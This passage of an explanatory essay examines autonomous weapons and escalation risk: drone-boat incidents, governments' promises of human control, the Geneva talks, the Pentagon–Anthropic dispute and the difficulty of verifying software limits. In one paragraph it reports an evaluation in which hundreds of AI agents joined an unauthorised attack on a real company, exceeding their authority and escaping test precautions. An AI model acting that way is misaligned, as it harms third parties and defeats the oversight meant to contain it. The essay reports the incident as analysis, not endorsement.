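Neither accident is evidence about autonomous targeting, and older technology has failed in similar ways. In November 2013 a drone hit an American warship off California, injuring two sailors and causing $30 million in damage. The Navy blamed a faulty control system and human error, according to Claims Journal (2014). But the boats in the second collision appear to have been a Saronic Corsair and a BlackSea GARC, and American forces used both designs as weapons within about a year. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that a Corsair carried out an attack at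 Bandar Abbas in July 2026, days before a GARC with an explosive warhead blew a hole in a retired ship during an exercise. If an armed boat's engine started by mistake, the crew towing it would be in much greater danger.

Civilian AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, have also exceeded their authority in tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an unauthorised attack on a real company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation in July. This matters to armed forces because they buy the same kind of general model, and OpenAI's own precautions failed to keep these agents inside the test. However, the agents controlled no weapons and were working on a task that rewarded hacking, so the incident isn't military evidence.

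### When nobody knows what an attack meant

None of the reported autonomous attacks is known to have started or widened a war. Libya and Ukraine were already at war, and the people under attack already knew the other side was trying to kill them. These cases show that armed forces have given up control over individual attacks, at least in tests, but they provide little evidence of how a government at peace would react to an autonomous attack.

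A government whose patrol ship is hit by a drone needs to know who sent it, whether anyone meant it to hit that ship, and whether more are coming. Radio signals might lead back to an operator, but a drone without a link emits none. Its chip is weak evidence of who sent it if anyone can buy the same chip second-hand. The sender may not be able to answer these questions either. India knew in 2022 that it had fired a missile into Pakistan, but a navy whose drone boat was searching for targets without a link might first learn of an attack from the country it had hit.

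A claim that the attack was a malfunction would also be hard to judge. Such claims become more believable the more often autonomous boats malfunction. This could help two governments that want to avoid a war, but it could also help a government that attacked on purpose escape the consequences.

A similar incident happened in September 2025, though apparently without autonomous targeting. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, treated the incursion as deliberate. Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had sent drones off course, and President Trump said it could have been a mistake. The drones killed nobody, and many seem to have been unarmed decoys. Poland called for consultations with its allies but didn't retaliate. Governments can evidently tolerate some doubt about whether an incident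 was deliberate when the damage is small, but this is weak evidence of what they would do after losing a ship's crew.

They may also decide whom to blame before the evidence is complete. An American Apache helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026) reports that President Trump blamed Iran by the next day. Two days later, AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* still said that Iran had "apparently" shot it down. Iran was the obvious suspect, a few months after the United States had attacked it, but a quick guess could easily be wrong in a crowded sea with several rival navies.

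Jamming could itself set off such an incident. Suppose one navy jams a strait to hide a convoy, without intending to threaten anyone. The other navy's armed boats lose their links, and their software is programmed to keep searching. A boat that travels at 30 knots for six hours could attack anything within about 330 km. Its owners may have programmed it to stay inside their own waters, but if that rule relies on satellite navigation, a false signal could lead the boat over the boundary without its computer detecting the crossing. If the boat then attacked, the jamming would have caused inadvertent escalation, and the attack itself would also be an accident.

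The navy could avoid this by programming its boats to abort whenever they lose contact. In a full war, an enemy could then defeat the whole fleet with jammers, which is why both sides in Ukraine are looking for alternatives. On a peacetime patrol, the navy would lose little more than some surveillance. The decision is hardest in a crisis, when officers must choose whether to change the setting before they know if a war is coming, and the rival navy can't see which setting they have chosen.

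## Documents: what governments have promised about human control

Governments have made several promises about human control of military AI since 2022. A rival navy can't see how a drone boat's software is set, but its government can read what the boat's owners have promised. Because diplomats argue over single words and seldom omit one by accident, the texts are good evidence of what officials would agree to, but much weaker evidence of what the software on any ship does.

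### What the texts require

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The United States launched the Political Declaration on military AI, a list of non-binding principles that more than 50 countries have endorsed, though not China or Russia. The other two texts in the table concern nuclear weapons.

| Text | Operative words | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
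| **Political Declaration (2023)** | "a responsible human chain of command and control" | Military AI in the endorsing countries |
| **American, British and French statement (2022)** | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" | Those countries' decisions on nuclear use |
| **Biden-Xi statement (2024)** | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | American and Chinese nuclear weapons |

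The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. Its firmer rules are about procedure and design. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or seek an operator's input. That rule should keep a boat that has lost its communications link from searching farther out, provided its computer can determine its position.

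The Political Declaration is broader and less strict. It says countries "should" train people to guard against automation bias and should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but it has no procedure for checking whether they comply.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the American directive to account for AI's progress, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to complete it. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version exists.

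The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move officers from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that fast wars and enemy progress may require "completely autonomous systems", which is close to what Robert Work feared in 2016. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but nobody has published a list of which decisions are critical.

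A law would be harder to undo than a directive, which the government that wrote it can easily rewrite alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a step toward such a law, though the panel's approval alone does not make the rules law.

### A human decision on unreliable advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said on record, in some form, that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan have said so in statements about AI, Pakistan by endorsing wording similar to the others' at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. Russia and India have nuclear doctrines that reserve the decision for political leaders but do not mention AI. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

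By contrast, a 2022 North Korean law requires the country's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The wording may mean only that officers have standing orders, or it may describe something like the Soviet Perimeter system.

The promises differ most in how much of the decision-making process they cover. Suppose one model labels a flash on a satellite image as a missile launch, another estimates a 91% chance of an attack, and a third ranks the possible responses. The president reads the summary and chooses the top-ranked response. This complies fully with the Biden-Xi statement because a person made the decision. But if the first model mislabeled sunlight on clouds as a launch, the president's control did little to prevent a mistaken response.

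The 2022 statement is better because "informing" plausibly covers warning, analysis and advice. But it still leaves governments to judge which actions are critical, and an officer who glances at a model's output is arguably involved. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, contained the same promise, but the final version that November omitted it.

The Biden administration made the promise an internal rule in October 2024, when it barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum replaced Biden's order and its associated guidance. The ban now depends on whether the new guidance repeats it. Congress also wrote into law in December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle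 of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But that principle applies to the last step of the process, not to the warning systems where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began.

Few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them, so their narrow promise to keep the final decision is believable, but it requires them to give up very little. They would have to give up more under a promise about warning software, because the three largest nuclear powers all reportedly want AI to process their data faster.

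### The Geneva conference

The only worldwide talks on autonomous weapons with a mandate to draft a text take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. They hold a review conference every five years, and the latest ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026.

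In September the American and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed from an expert group's draft of possible rules, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which summarises a Washington Post report. The deletions included a requirement that a person verify a target selected by AI before a strike, and the words "predictably" and "reliably". UNN's headline is misleading because the draft had no force, but the deletions show what the two governments did not want to promise.

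Most countries arrived in Geneva wanting to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was cut back over the last night. At about 2 am the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 am both phrases had been removed, and the countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for a publisher that favours a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome.

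The expert group now has two years to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The new mandate is a step forward, because the previous one, from 2023, was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". But it is a small step after more than ten years of talks, and Russia or the United States can still veto whatever the group writes.

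Supporters of a treaty argue that governments must agree on limits before armies come to depend on these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, adds that autonomous weapons make it unclear who is responsible for unlawful killings and could weaken the legal restraints that protect civilians. The changes in American policy since June support another argument, that national rules last only as long as a government wants them. In October, 163 countries backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

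The United States and Russia have argued for years that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, since an army that attacks civilians breaks the law whether a person or a program chose the target. American diplomats have argued that autonomy could make strikes more precise, so a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Both governments also doubt that anyone can write rules for weapons that have no agreed definition. Trump opposes international limits on AI more generally. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

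Existing law seems adequate for judging a case like the Minab school strike, since the UN mission reached its finding without any new rule about AI. It is less adequate for preventing such strikes, because it doesn't specify how much testing or human checking a weapon needs.

Neither side's argument has much to do with escalation. Humanitarian law exists mainly to protect civilians and wounded or captured soldiers. If software caused the fleets of two nuclear powers to fire on each other, they could start a war while obeying every rule on civilian protection. The deleted clause on human verification would have helped prevent this, but the ban campaigners most want, on weapons that target people, would not.

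Countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Several of Russia's neighbours have since left the landmine treaty because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons could make such weapons less acceptable, but it would probably not bind the navies most likely to meet in the strait.

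### Britain and the dispute with Anthropic

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Officials are reportedly considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets. They could do so without changing the policy's wording, because "context-appropriate" could mean that a person chooses each target on a quiet patrol but chooses only the area when the enemy is jamming.

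The sharpest dispute in the United States has been between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over restrictions on the use of Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under special terms, then asked that September for permission to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court petition that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The talks failed, and in early 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Military contractors could no longer use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

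The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their officers, not a private company, should decide how to use a weapon within the law. It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse a task the military thought it had paid for. If that happened during a battle, the officer using Claude would lose some control too. Anthropic argues that its models aren't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, that it has the right to refuse to sell them for that purpose, and that the government punished it for saying so in public.

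Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won once in court. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one supply chain designation of Anthropic was illegal retaliation for protected speech. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works, a mistake the company could have "readily dispelled" if asked. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

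On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that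 favoured the government.

Neither court had to decide whether a language model is safe in an autonomous weapon. Even if Anthropic won completely, it could only keep its own models out of such weapons, and the Pentagon could buy a model from a supplier that allows this use. A supplier's refusal can delay a military and make it explain itself, but it does not replace a rule that covers all suppliers.

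### What the United States and China have agreed

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match almost word for word, except that one calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the other calls it AI. Neither text defines an incident, so the term might cover a chatbot that helps a criminal, a drone boat that fires on a frigate, or both.

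Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the governments were still setting up the channel. The dialogue does not appear to have produced any joint rules or test results so far.

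The most specific result came from Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The only detailed account is from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

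The second version is much weaker. February's attack on Iran would have met this standard even if software had chosen all of the first day's 1,000 targets, because people launched the attack. A patrol boat sinking a coastguard cutter probably wouldn't count as a major operation. A person can also be involved without making the decision.

VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement after the talks. In China's official account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", without referring to military decisions. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration, as published in Xinhua's *Full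 text* (2026), does not mention AI.

An unwritten understanding is still useful if officers on both sides hear about it and plan accordingly, but they would need to know which decisions it covers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and developing them would be a sensible first task for the dialogue.

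### Matching remedies to dangers

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in 2021, modelled on an agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters at sea. The 1972 agreement requires captains to keep clear of each other, signal what they are doing and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It doesn't limit the number of ships or weapons. Officers from the two navies have also met to review incidents.

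The old agreement suits crewless craft poorly because it defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and it covers only "manned" aircraft. A new one could require armed drone boats to stay 10 km from foreign warships and to send a standard signal whenever their software is allowed to fire. A boat at 30 knots takes almost 11 minutes to travel 10 km, which leaves time for a radio call, though a missile covers that distance in ten seconds.

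Such rules address inadvertent escalation and machines that react to each other, but they do little to stop a government that wants a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea even though the agreement was in force.

Automatic barriers between conventional and nuclear systems address entanglement. A military could program its targeting software not to propose a strike on an early-warning radar, or on any launcher that might carry a nuclear warhead, without a senior commander's approval. It can do this without waiting for a treaty. But the barrier depends on an accurate list, and the Minab school was on the wrong list for years. An enemy that learned the software avoided certain launchers could also park its conventional missiles beside them.

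Longer decision times help when people approve proposals without real judgement. If the officer with 72 seconds for each proposal received only a fifth as many, she would have six minutes for each. For nuclear forces, governments could give up launch on warning or store warheads away from their missiles. Either step would reduce the danger from a false alarm, because nobody would launch within minutes. The main objection to storing warheads separately is that both sides might race to put them back during a crisis. If one side needed 12 hours and the other 24, the slower side would spend half a day fearing a first strike. Separate storage is therefore safest for countries with submarines that can retaliate in the meantime.

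Hotlines help governments deal with an accident after it has happened. Under a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow must tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar duty for autonomous weapons would clearly be useful after a stray shot, but it would depend on governments making and answering the calls. India didn't use its hotlines in 2022, and China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If an autonomous boat had no radio link when it fired, its owners may also have no useful information to share for hours.

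Each navy has an incentive to delegate decisions to machines because its rival might do so. None of these remedies directly removes that incentive. Doing so would require giving each navy some assurance that the other's officers were still making the decisions.

### Checking a promise about software

Arms inspectors have been most successful with things that are large and slow to change. A new missile silo takes years to dig, so an inspector's count stays roughly correct for some time after the visit. A navy can change a boat's software in minutes, so an inspection of that software could quickly be out of date.

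Suppose two navies agree that none of their armed boats may choose targets. One has 500 boats and secretly runs forbidden software on 25 of them. An inspector who can recognise the software and checks 20 boats at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation. That might be enough to deter cheating. But if the crews can load permitted software before each visit and switch back afterwards, the chance falls to zero, however many boats the inspector checks.

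An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with a later copy's fingerprint. A match would not prove that the boat was running that copy at sea, and the approved program might itself contain an autonomous mode that a later command could switch on. Inspectors would need to study the code to rule out such a mode, but no navy wants to show its rival exactly what its software fails to recognise.

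Human approval is even harder to see, because a missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a program ordered the launch. If a boat returns fire after a fifth of a second, nobody reviewed that shot. But a 30-second delay doesn't prove that an officer made the decision, since the programmers may have added the delay.

If a navy handed over the tamper-proof records that Altmann and Sauer proposed, they would show that an officer pressed a button, and perhaps that the system's proposal was on her screen for nine seconds. They couldn't show whether she had thought about it, though a log of 400 approvals and no rejections would strongly suggest that she hadn't.

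Governments can therefore check promises about behaviour much more easily than promises about control. Radar can show whether an armed boat stayed 10 km away, and satellites can count boats in harbour. An agreement limited to such observable behaviour would leave the software unregulated, but each side could see for itself when the other broke it. Even this would take more cooperation than the nuclear powers have managed recently. New START, the last American-Russian treaty with nuclear inspections, expired in February 2026, and the inspections had stopped six years earlier.
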